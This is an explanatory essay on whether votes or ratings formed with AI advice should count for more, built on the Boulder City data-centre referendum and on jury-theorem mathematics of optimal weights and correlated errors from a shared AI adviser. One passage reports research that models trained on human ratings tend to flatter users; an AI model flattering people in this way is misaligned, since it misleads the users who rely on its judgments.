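# Should AI-Assisted Judgments Count for More in Collective Decisions About AI?

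## What it means for an AI-assisted judgment to count for more

Collective decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) draw on the judgments of many people. Citizens vote on where data centres may be built, residents speak at public hearings, and raters compare the outputs of AI models for the companies that train them. An AI-assisted judgment is an answer that a person forms with advice or analysis from an AI system. Some people now make their judgments this way, and some of the systems they use are far better than others. Whether AI-assisted judgments should count for more than unassisted ones is partly an old dispute in democratic theory over whether people who know more should have more say, and partly a newer one about who gets good advice.

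On 3 November 2026, voters in Boulder City, Nevada, decided whether to allow data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI systems run, on city-owned land in the Eldorado Valley. The city bought more than 100,000 acres there in 1995, and any new kind of use needs the voters' approval under its charter. They approved geothermal energy in 2007 and battery storage, among other technologies, in 2022, according to the official explanation in the City of Boulder City's *Ballot Question 1*. A conservation easement keeps most of the area closed to development, so Question 1 concerned roughly 14,000 acres. A Yes vote would have allowed the city council to sign leases with data-centre companies, but would not have required it to. Nearly 71 percent voted No, as Heath reported in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (2026).

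Other places voted the same way. The side that favoured limits won 40 of the 41 local measures on data centres that day, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters passed five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, along with some milder rules. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they turned down a review requirement for certain developments. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, and that voters across the ten states had to weigh jobs, investment and property-tax revenue against demand for water and electricity, noise and pressure on local grids.

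Some of the people voting that autumn had asked a chatbot first. A Pew Research Center (2026) survey found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly one in four use them every day. Only 10 to 15 percent of Americans use them to learn about elections, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spends hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The voters whom reporters interviewed were mostly choosing between candidates, and no one knows how many people in Boulder City consulted an AI system about Question 1. One voter there might give the whole voter pamphlet to one of the strongest AI models, have it check the claims about water and rent against outside sources, and argue with it for an evening. Her neighbour might only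 skim the pamphlet over breakfast, and their votes would count the same.

The same situation arises in decisions that aren't made by public vote. Collective decisions about AI come in three main kinds. The most familiar are public votes, together with the laws that elected legislators pass. Consultations are another kind. Officials hold hearings, or convene a citizens' assembly, a representative group of people who meet to debate a policy and advise on it, and then decide for themselves how to use the advice. In 2026, hundreds of Boulder City residents mobilised against a separate data centre, proposed for federal land inside the city limits, and flooded public meetings, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Boulder City residents rally against data center proposal over environmental concerns*. Votes and consultations can overlap. Nine of the 41 measures in Bonatesta's count were non-binding,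 so the results were legally only advice.

The remaining kind is human feedback. Companies that train AI models ask people, called annotators, to rate or compare the models' outputs, and use the ratings as training data. The pooled ratings affect how a model treats everyone who uses it, though few annotators would describe their work as taking part in a collective decision. For example, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues noted in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that annotators tend to reward replies that echo their own views, and that models trained on the ratings tend to flatter. They also noted that developers have to choose when a model should take sides on a contested question, and that some had begun to seek the public's input on that choice.

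### Judgments, preferences and interests

A vote on a data centre can express several things, and a human or AI adviser can improve some of them more easily than others. The official voter pamphlet, the Clark County Election Department's *Ballot Questions* (2026), contains examples of each in its arguments for and against Question 1.

Supporters wrote that the cooling system would need a single filling of about 300,000 gallons, a third of the waste water the town discharges in a day, and almost nothing afterwards. Opponents wrote that most of the water a data centre uses goes into generating its electricity. Both are judgments, meaning answers that can be correct or incorrect. A good adviser would point out that both can be correct, since supporters were counting water at the site and opponents water at the power station.

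Opponents also reminded readers that Boulder City had turned away casinos, adult entertainment and dispensaries, all of which could have brought in tax revenue. A resident's wish to keep the town that way is a preference. She may be wrong about how a data centre would change the town, but data on its cooling water use couldn't show that her preference is wrong.

An interest is what is at stake for a person, whether or not she has noticed it. Revenue from leases in the valley helps keep the town's property taxes among the lowest in Nevada, and supporters expected data centres to pay at least ten times as much rent per acre as solar farms. Opponents warned that households could end up paying for new power lines and water treatment through higher utility rates. A tenant who has never heard of Question 1 still has an interest in the price of electricity, and so does her child, who cannot vote.

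In practice the three are hard to separate. Answering "Would a data centre raise my bills?" requires a judgment about an interest. Answering "Should the city allow data centres?" requires several judgments, about water, rents and how strict the council would be with a developer, and also a preference about how much desert to trade for how much money. The ballot offered only Yes or No, so the count doesn't show which votes depended on a belief about water and which on a feeling about the town. The voters' other choices don't help much. Heath reported that on the same day they gave about 77 percent of the vote to a mayor who had been open to a data centre for the revenue.

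*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, a 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, points out in discussing Aristotle's view of democracy that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate. An evening with an AI adviser may therefore change what the resident wants as well as what she believes. The distinction between preferences and judgments still matters, because only a judgment can be right or wrong in the sense that measuring accuracy requires.

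That measure is competence, the probability that a person picks the correct option on a question that has one. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a competence of 0.5, and someone who gets nine in ten right has a competence of 0.9. Someone fooled by a misleading source may score well below 0.5. Jury theorems, mathematical results on how often a group vote is correct, start from this number. A person's competence depends on the type of question, so a retired water engineer may have a lot of it on cooling systems and very little on commercial rents. It is not obvious that the word applies at all to the question of what kind of town Boulder City ought to be.

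### Formal weight and influence

A judgment can "count for more" in two senses. The first is having more formal weight. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many individual votes or ratings into one collective result, and a vote's formal weight is how much it counts under that procedure. Boulder City used the usual rule, which gave each Yes or No vote a weight of one and compared the totals.

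Suppose instead that every AI-assisted vote had a weight of *w* and every other vote had a weight of one. If everyone who voted Yes had used AI and nobody who voted No had, Yes would have won with any *w* above about 2.4, the ratio of 71 to 29. If only half of the Yes voters had used it, and still nobody on the other side, *w* would have had to be nearly 4. If AI use had been equally common on both sides, both totals would have grown in the same proportion and no weight would have changed the winner, because extra weight can change a result only when the people who receive it vote differently from the rest.

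The other meaning is influence, a person's effect on the outcome by any route. Formal weight is one route among many. A resident who speaks at a hearing, for example, has influence but no formal weight. In February 2026 the city clerk's office published a notice, *Volunteers Needed for Ballot Question Committee*, asking for people to write the official arguments on Question 1. The volunteers had one vote each, like everyone else, but they also had their arguments printed in the official pamphlet. The council members who put the question on the ballot had even more influence, because without them there would have been no question to vote on.

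AI can increase a person's influence without any change to the rules. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman describes how this could happen at each stage of a citizens' initiative, a law that members of the public propose and put to a vote. A language model can now draft a text that would survive in court, which activists once needed lawyers to do. Campaign software can identify the people most likely to sign and send volunteers to their streets, and during the campaign each voter can receive an individually written message. Altman's main example is a fictional referendum set in 2029, and in places he is much more confident about what AI can do than his evidence allows. But AI can add to influence in these ways even without the more dramatic abilities he describes. The resident who spent an evening with her AI model could have written a better argument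 for the pamphlet or persuaded three neighbours, and she would then have influenced the result more by doing that than by voting.

Formal weights are easier to change in some settings than in others. A company could double the weight of some annotators' ratings by altering its own training procedure, while a town would need at least a new law to double the weight of some residents' votes.

### How much of the answer comes from the AI

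"AI-assisted" covers very different uses of AI. At one end of the range, a person uses AI to look up facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter who photographed his Maryland primary ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for bullet points on each candidate. He checked some of the links and then made his own choices. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours the previous time.

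Other people take a recommendation from an AI. Chris Johnson of Atlanta asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Georgia primary was the most libertarian, and after some resistance it gave him a name. He said afterwards that he felt "a bit lazy" and wasn't sure that everything was correct. Mia Taylor of Los Angeles asked Claude whom to vote for. It declined at first, but after she explained her politics and asked for strategic options, it advised her to back the incumbent mayor. Such recommendations start from the user's own values but rely on judgments that the user mostly did not make.

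A person might also let the AI answer for them. The AI Frontiers commentary describes a digital proxy that learns someone's views from past votes and conversations, fills in the ballot where those views are clear, and asks only when it is unsure. The commentary presents voting by proxy as far more speculative than advice. But letting the AI answer requires no new technology in human feedback, since an annotator can paste two outputs into a chatbot and submit whichever one it picks.

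On Question 1, a voter with the first habit would ask the AI how much water a closed-loop cooling system uses. A voter with the second would ask how to vote if low utility bills matter most to them, and a voter with the third would let the AI decide their vote. The first habit can turn into the second more easily than it seems, because whoever summarises a pamphlet decides what to leave out. Rafael Batista, a researcher who studies AI's effects on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the way a voter was already leaning, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Where the AI supplies the whole answer, the judgment may be only the AI's, even though it is submitted under a person's name, so it is doubtful whether there is still a person's judgment to give weight to.

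### Two questions

An epistocracy is a political system that gives more power to people judged more knowledgeable or competent. The classic example is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. A town that gave extra votes to residents with good AI advice, on the grounds that they were more likely to be right, would be a small epistocracy. A company that gave more weight to its more accurate annotators would be using a similar rule outside politics, where the objections to epistocracy may or may not apply.

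Two questions follow, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether greater competence earns greater weight. If the advised resident is more likely to be right about the water, should her answer count for more than her neighbour's? The second is what to do when people have unequal access to the source of that competence. She may have had a paid subscription, a free evening and the habit of using such tools, while her neighbour had none of these.

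If the city gave every household the same excellent adviser, the second question would matter less, but the first would remain because some people would use the adviser better than others, or ignore it. If everyone agreed that votes must stay equal, that would settle the first question for public elections. The second would still be open, since a resident with an adviser could still write the pamphlet and persuade the neighbors.

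## Condorcet's jury theorem and the best weights for unequal judges

Whether the advised resident's answer should count for more than her neighbour's is partly a mathematical question. If the only aim is to reach the right answer, someone knows how competent each person is, and people make mistakes independently, then each person has an exact best weight that depends only on her own competence. This result dates from around 1980 and builds on a much older theorem about equally competent voters.

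The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the older theorem in 1785. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025), scholars forgot it until Duncan Black revived it in the 1950s, and the political scientist Bernard Grofman named it the Condorcet jury theorem.

### Majorities of equal judges

The theorem concerns majority votes and makes five assumptions. The group has two options. One of them is correct, though many political questions may not have a correct option. Every voter has the same competence, *p*, which is above 0.5. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Everyone votes sincerely, for the option she believes to be correct.

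Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability of a correct majority is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. The product pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that a particular set of *k* people are right and the rest wrong, and C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The sum starts at the smallest majority. For three voters at 0.6 it has two terms, 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 for two right votes and 0.6³ for three, which add up to 0.648. A majority of eleven such voters is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

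The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. If 101 voters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, about 61 will be right on average, with a typical variation (standard deviation) of about five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. In a larger group, the standard deviation is smaller relative to the group's size, so the majority is even less likely to be wrong.

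Another way to see this is to add two voters at a time. The new pair can change the result only if the existing margin is one vote and both vote against the side that is ahead. When that happens, they either correct a wrong decision or overturn a right one, and a correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely. When p is 0.6, that ratio is 1.5, so each additional pair helps on balance.

The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are slightly less accurate than a coin toss. If each voter has a 0.48 chance of being right, the majority is right about 34 percent of the time in a group of 101, and only about 10 percent of the time in a group of 1,001. Voters could easily be this inaccurate if they shared a misunderstanding. For example, readers of the Boulder City pamphlet might have taken the figure of 300,000 gallons to include the water used in generating the electricity. Dietrich and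 Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, reply that systematic incompetence is unstable, because someone who discovers that she is usually wrong can reverse her answers. But a voter in a one-off local referendum may never find out whether she was right.

The theorem assumes sincere voting, but a voter who cares only about the outcome can have a reason to vote insincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote makes a difference only if the other eight are split four to four. In that case, four competent people believe he is innocent, which should make her less sure of his guilt, and she may decide to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a man they all believed guilty. The problem matters less in a large electorate, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight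 preference for voting honestly outweighs the reason to vote insincerely.

### Deriving the best weights

Real voters are not equally competent, but this matters less in a large group of independent voters, because their average competence decides the outcome. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) report in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty if average competence is above one half, and zero if it is below.

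Small groups are less predictable. In an example from Grofman and his co-authors, one voter is always right and two are right 28 percent of the time. Their average competence is 52 percent, yet the majority is right only 48 percent of the time. Adding people can also make a small group worse. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time. If two judges who are each right 60 percent of the time join her and the three decide by majority, the figure falls to 79 percent, and it takes about thirty such judges to bring it back up to 90. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews work showing that some groups therefore have a best size, beyond which each new member makes the majority less likely to be right.

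This harm comes from counting the votes equally. With the right weights, a new judge can never reduce accuracy, since the rule could always ignore her. If judges err independently and the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the most accurate rule is to give each judge the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), add up the weights on each side, and choose the heavier side. This is called the log-odds weight because p/(1 − p) is the odds that the judge is right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm whose heads of production, marketing and personnel share a goal but may differ in how well they can tell which decision will achieve it. Shapley and Grofman reached the same theorem separately in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*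 (1984), and noted that engineers already knew the mathematics from pattern recognition.

The weight follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In its odds form, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false.

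Take the hypothesis that Yes is the correct answer. Before anyone votes, the odds on it are 1 to 1. Now a judge with competence *p* votes Yes. If Yes is correct, she had a probability *p* of voting that way, and if No is correct, she had a probability 1 − p. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds on Yes by p/(1 − p). By the same reasoning, a No vote from her would have divided them by p/(1 − p). (This step assumes that she is equally good at recognising a correct Yes and a correct No.)

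Since the judges err independently, their likelihood ratios simply multiply. Once everyone has voted,

odds on Yes = (product of p/(1 − p) over the Yes voters) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over the No voters).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds on Yes) = (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over the Yes voters) − (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over the No voters).

Yes is more likely than No exactly when the odds are above 1. This happens when this difference is positive, meaning that the Yes side has the greater total weight. Choosing the side with more weight therefore gives the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no rule can do better.

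If the options are not equally likely at the start, the sum also includes the logarithm of the starting odds as a constant. For example, if three out of four similar claims by developers have turned out to be true, the Yes side starts with a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1, which equals one extra Yes vote from a judge who is right 75% of the time. Shapley and Grofman point out that the individual weights stay the same and only the majority needed to win changes.

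A judge with a competence of 0.5 gets no weight, because her vote is as informative as a coin toss. The weight is 1.10 at 0.75, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as competence approaches 1. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the best rule counts the person's vote for the other side, since a reliably wrong vote is as informative as a reliably right one. A town could hardly count a resident's Yes as a No, so a public rule would have to set the minimum weight at zero or, more plausibly, at one.

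Shapley and Grofman found it counterintuitive that a judge's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group. Her power, however, does. In a group of three with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the strongest judge's weight exceeds the other two weights combined, so the best rule is to let her decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, the other two together outweigh her, and the best rule becomes simple majority. The strongest judge then has only one vote among three, even though her competence and weight haven't changed.

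### One expert among four

In a hypothetical case, Boulder City asks a panel of five whether a developer's claim about cooling water is true. One member is a retired water engineer with a competence of 0.9, and the other four are residents with a competence of 0.6. The best weight for the engineer is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, and the best weight for each resident is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The four residents' weights add up to 1.622, so the engineer outvotes them even when they all disagree with her. With these weights, the panel always decides as the engineer does, so it is right 90 percent of the time.

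A simple majority vote does much worse. If the engineer is right, at least two of the four residents must also be right, which happens with probability 0.821. If she is wrong, at least three of them must be right, which happens with probability 0.475. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475, or about 78.6 percent. Equal votes raise the panel's error rate from 10 percent to about 21.4 percent.

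Six residents would have to agree to overrule her, since six times 0.405 is 2.433. Even then the evidence would be nearly balanced. Their votes multiply the odds on their answer by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and her vote divides them by 9, so their answer would have only about a 56 percent chance of being right. All six would agree against her so rarely that the larger panel would be right 90.1 percent of the time, hardly better than she is alone.

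The residents would have more to contribute with a second engineer on the panel. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group in which two members are each right with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.6. Simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time and a single expert 90 percent, but the best weights reach 92.7 percent. With those weights, the two experts decide the question when they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the other three settle it by majority, which is how the less competent members improve the result.

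### What weighting gains in a large electorate

The advantage of weighting shrinks quickly as a competent group grows. The table uses the same mix of judges as the first panel, with one in five at 0.9 and the rest at 0.6, all independent.

| Judges | Simple majority | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| 25 | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| 105 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

With 105 judges, the two rules almost never differ in a way that matters. Grofman and colleagues mentioned the same pattern in 1983 as a preliminary finding.

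A large group of less skilled judges can be as reliable as a few skilled ones. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) defines Φ as the sum over all judges of (p − 0.5) × ln(p/(1 − p)). It proves that under the best weights the probability of error is at most e^(−Φ/2), and that this probability can be small only if Φ is large. The engineer contributes about 0.88 to Φ and a resident about 0.04, so it takes roughly 22 residents to add as much as one engineer. That is a lot of people for a panel, but few for a town with thousands of residents.

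*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) gives an extreme case. Three thousand independent voters, each with a 0.525 probability of being right, are collectively right about 99.7 percent of the time. Adding one voter with a probability of 0.73, and ten times the weight of each of the others, raises this by less than 0.003 percentage points. In an electorate like that, giving extra votes to the well advised would barely improve accuracy. This result depends largely on the three thousand voters being independent, and voters who consult the same AI system may not be.

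Even in a large electorate, extra votes for better judges can make a large difference when average competence is close to one half. In the earlier example of 1,001 voters at 0.48, the majority is right about 10 percent of the time. If good advice raises 101 of them to 0.7 and leaves their errors independent, average competence rises to just above 0.5, and with equal votes the majority is right about 56 percent of the time. Giving each of the 101 a second vote raises that figure to about 90 percent, and giving them five votes each raises it to 99.9 percent. Good advice for more people would also raise it. If 200 voters reached 0.7 instead of 101, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time with equal votes, which is higher than the figure for 101 voters with double votes.

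Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, assumes that we know nothing about how competent voters are and treats each voter's competence as a random draw from a distribution with an average of one half. An electorate drawn this way has zero probability of satisfying Condorcet's conclusion that the majority becomes certain to be right as the electorate grows. Romaniega Sancho proposes weights that rise with competence but stay between one and some fixed maximum, so that nobody has less than one vote. The paper proves that such weights can make Condorcet's conclusion hold for almost any electorate, even if the weights contain random measurement errors.

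The pessimistic half of this argument depends heavily on the assumption that average competence is exactly 0.5. If voters' competences were drawn independently with an average of 0.51, a large enough electorate would be almost certain to be right without any weights. We can't infer from a neutral prior whether the voters of Boulder City average above or below one half when they judge claims about cooling water. The argument does make a strong case for weighting in small groups and in electorates whose average competence is near or below one half. Those electorates would also be harmed most if the extra votes went to the wrong people.

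### When the weights are wrong

All of this assumes that someone knows how competent each judge is. Suppose the water engineer has impressive credentials but has not kept up with the field, so her competence is 0.6, like everyone else's. The panel still gives her the weight of a 0.9 judge, and she decides alone. The next table compares three rules when her competence is 0.9 and when it is 0.6.

| Rule | Engineer really at 0.9 | Engineer really at 0.6 |
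|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 78.6% | 68.3% |
| Three votes for the engineer | 89.0% | 63.6% |
| Engineer decides alone | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Letting her decide alone gains 11.4 points over equal votes if she is a real expert and loses 8.3 points if she isn't, so it is better than equal votes as long as the chance that she is a real expert is above about 42 percent. The panel could instead give her three votes, so that only a unanimous group of residents can overrule her. Compared with letting her decide alone, this loses one point if she is a real expert and gains 3.6 points if she isn't. Letting her decide alone is better than giving her three votes only if the panel is at least 78 percent sure that she is a real expert.

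For a single decision, a judge whose competence is uncertain should be weighted by her expected competence. If her competence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, her expected competence is 0.75 and her weight should be 1.10, half what it would be if she were known to be at 0.9. Uncertainty about who is competent is therefore a reason for more equal weights, even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

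Small errors in the weights often don't affect the group's decision. Shapley and Grofman stress that many different sets of weights produce the same rule, because all that matters is which combinations of people can win. An error does damage only when it changes those combinations. Whether the engineer's competence is 0.84 or 0.99, she should decide alone, as long as the four residents really are at 0.6.

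The obvious way to estimate competence is to test people, but a short test can mislead badly. Someone with competence 0.6 has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least nine of ten independent questions right. If a panel has four such residents, there is about a 17 percent chance that at least one will look like an expert. The real engineer has a 35 percent chance of a perfect score, and putting that score into the formula would give her infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich study this method and show that it works well when everyone has answered enough test questions. For very short tests, they analyse a more cautious weight, the share of correct answers minus one half. This weight is never infinite, but a group that uses it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding member. They also note that when competences have to be estimated, no rule is best for every possible set of true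 competences.

A group can also ask its members to rate one another. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) assumes that a rater with competence *q* estimates the competence of an expert whose true competence is *p* as qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is how often the two would agree if they answered independently. A rater at 0.8 would put the engineer at 0.74 and the residents at 0.56. The resulting weights, about 1.05 and 0.24, are much too low, but the engineer still narrowly outweighs all four residents, so the panel reaches the same decisions as it would with the correct weights. A rater at 0.4 would rank the best judge last, putting her at 0.42 and the residents at 0.48. Peer ratings work only if the raters are better than chance, and a group that suspects its average competence is below one half can't assume that.

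Many expert panels give numbers instead of votes, which somewhat changes the choice between equal weights and performance weights. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* analyses groups that pool numerical estimates, and describes related practical work on topics such as the choice of seed variables, which are quantities whose true values the organisers can use to score the experts. Suppose that five people estimate a data centre's yearly water use. One has a typical error of 10 percent and the others 20 percent, and their errors are independent and have no common bias. A plain average of the five has a typical error of 8.2 percent, which is better than the best expert alone. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each person's typical error, so the expert's estimate counts four times as much as anyone else's, and the typical error falls to 7.1 percent. If the supposed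 expert is no better than the others, the same weights give a typical error of 11.2 percent, against 8.9 percent for the plain average. The possible gain is about one percentage point and the possible loss more than two, so performance weights are worth using here only if the organisers are fairly confident that the scoring has identified the right person.

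## What happens when many voters consult the same AI

The log-odds weight is best only when judges err independently, and people who ask the same AI model the same question may not. If the model misreads a developer's figures on cooling water, everyone who relies on its answer makes the same mistake. Shared advice can make the electorate as a whole less accurate even when it makes every voter more accurate. It also changes the weight an advised voter deserves, sometimes to well below one vote.

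### What independence requires

In a jury theorem, votes are independent if, once we know the correct answer, learning how some judges voted doesn't help us predict how the others voted. The probability of any pattern of votes, given that answer, is then the product of the individual probabilities. Two good judges will usually vote the same way because both are usually right, but their errors can still be independent.

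Error correlation, written ρ, is the degree to which judges are wrong on the same questions. For two judges who are each wrong on a share q of the questions,

ρ = (share on which both are wrong − q²) / (q × (1 − q)).

The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Two judges who are each wrong on 30 percent of questions are both wrong on 9 percent if ρ is 0, and on about 17 percent if ρ is 0.4.

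Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent only if the state of the world, such as whether the defendant is guilty, is their latest common cause. That could hold if each juror found a separate clue. In a courtroom, however, all the jurors hear the same evidence, and it can mislead all of them, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. She would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not change her prediction of the eleventh.

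In Dietrich and List's model, the jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed. A bigger jury removes mistakes in reading the evidence but cannot repair the evidence itself. If the evidence points the right way with probability *e*, and a majority reads it correctly with probability *M*, then

P(correct majority) = e × M + (1 − e) × (1 − M).

As the jury grows, *M* approaches 1 and the expression approaches *e*. If the evidence is sound 90 percent of the time and each juror has a 60 percent chance of reading it correctly, a jury of 11 is right about 70 percent of the time and a jury of 101 about 88 percent. No jury of any size can be right more than 90 percent of the time.

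Boulder City's voters all received the same pamphlet, so they would not have been fully independent even without AI. If a resident learns about the question only from a chatbot, its answer is all the evidence she has, and everyone else who asked has that same evidence.

An older literature instead models dependence with an opinion leader who does not vote but whom each voter copies with probability π, relying on her own judgment otherwise. Karge (2026) recounts in *Bridging Dependence* that Boland, Proschan and Tong gave the leader the same competence as the voters, and that Goodin and Spiekermann later let the two differ. Because these voters still have their own access to the facts, the majority in a large group can still approach certainty of being right, provided that copying is rare enough.

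When the leader is wrong, a voter with a competence of 0.6 is right only if she doesn't copy the leader and then judges correctly, which has probability 0.6 × (1 − π). This is above one half as long as π, the probability of copying, is below one sixth, in which case a large electorate outvotes the leader's mistakes. If π is above one sixth, the majority in a large electorate sides with the leader even when the leader is wrong.

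Suppose the leader is an AI adviser that is right 90 percent of the time, and each of 1,000 voters copies it on 30 percent of questions. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60 to 69 percent, but the majority's accuracy falls from nearly 100 percent to 90 percent, because when the adviser is wrong, only about 42 percent of voters answer correctly.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as a given correlated group. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

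effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

The formula for the effective number of independent judges comes from the variance of an average. The average of *n* independent errors has 1/n of the variance of a single error. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the effective number of judges is its inverse, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.25, even a million judges are only about as accurate as four independent ones.

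Karge shows that when voters copy an equally competent leader with probability π, their votes have a correlation of π². If they copy 30 percent of the time, the correlation is only 0.09, but that is enough to make 1,000 votes equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of how often a majority is right, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a thousand voters, each right 60 percent of the time, copy an equally competent leader 30 percent of the time. The formula gives eleven effective votes, which would produce a correct majority about 75 percent of the time, but the real majority is right only 60 percent of the time because the leader always decides the outcome. If they copy the leader 10 percent of the time, the formula gives 91 effective votes, which would be right about 97 percent of the time, but the real majority is right 99.8 percent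 of the time. The difference depends on whether shared errors are large enough to swing the majority, which can't be determined from the average correlation alone.

### A hundred followers among a thousand voters

In a hypothetical vote, 1,000 people decide a question that has a correct answer. Nine hundred judge independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The other hundred all follow one AI adviser, which is right 90 percent of the time.

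If each voter has one vote, the correct side is practically certain to win when the adviser is right. When the adviser is wrong, at least 501 of the 900 must be right to outvote the bloc. On average 540 are right, with a standard deviation of about 15, so they outvote the bloc about 99.7 percent of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.997, or about 99.97 percent.

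Now suppose officials notice that each follower is right 90 percent of the time, and give her the weight due to an independent judge of that quality. That weight is 2.197/0.405, or about 5.4 ordinary votes. The bloc now has 542 votes, and at least 722 of the 900 other voters would have to be right to overrule it when it is wrong. In practice this never happens, so the adviser decides every time and accuracy falls to 90 percent. Even two votes per follower would reduce accuracy to about 92.5 percent. If the adviser were right 99 percent of the time, letting it decide alone would still be less accurate than giving every voter one vote.

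The officials mistakenly counted one judge as a hundred. Strnad's remedy is to weight pieces of information instead of people. Each independent piece of information gets the log-odds weight for the answer it would yield alone, and the voters who rely on it split that weight. Strnad's example of 3,000 weak voters and one stronger voter changes if the 3,000 all follow a single internet post. If the rule still weights them as independent, they outvote the stronger voter (eleven would be enough), and the group is right 52.5 percent of the time. If it counts them as one signal, the stronger voter decides, and the group is right 73 percent of the time.

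The correction divides 5.4 votes among the hundred followers of the AI, giving each about a twentieth of a vote. The electorate would then err less than once in a billion decisions. So the argument from accuracy, applied correctly, reduces these advised voters' share of the vote. No town would do that, and there is little need to, since with equal votes the electorate errs only about once in 3,000 decisions.

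The result changes if the other 900 are poor judges. Suppose they share no common source, but each is right only 48 percent of the time. Without the bloc, their majority would be right about 11 or 12 percent of the time. With the bloc and equal votes, the electorate is right about 88.5 percent of the time, and giving the bloc enough extra votes to decide the outcome raises this to 90 percent. Almost all of the improvement comes from a hundred people having good advice, and the extra votes add only 1.5 points.

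| Competence of the 900 | One vote each | Bloc decides | Bloc counts as one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 88.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 93.7% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 99.97% | 90% | over 99.99% |

(In the top row, the last column gives the 900 a weight of zero instead of a negative one.)

Extra weight for the bloc helps when the adviser is more accurate than the whole electorate would be with equal votes, so the adviser should be compared with the electorate rather than with a typical voter. In this example, equal votes work better once voters' competence exceeds about 0.505, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

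That conclusion depends on the 900 being independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same pamphlet, which misleads its readers one time in ten, and that each reads it correctly with probability 0.6. With equal votes, the electorate is then right about 90 percent of the time, no more often than the adviser alone. The accuracy argument for equal votes therefore depends on how independent the unadvised voters are, as well as the advised ones.

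Equal votes also stop protecting the electorate once the bloc is large enough. With 200 followers and 800 independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 91 percent of the time, because the 800 can rarely outvote the bloc when the adviser is wrong. The threshold is again one sixth of the electorate. Between 10 and 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, which is not far below that. But they use several different models, and few of them simply vote as a chatbot suggests.

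Partial copying does much less damage. If the hundred followed the adviser only half the time and otherwise used their own judgment, also with a competence of 0.6, each would have an overall competence of 0.75. If each then received the corresponding weight of 2.7 votes, the electorate would be right about 99.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than with equal votes.

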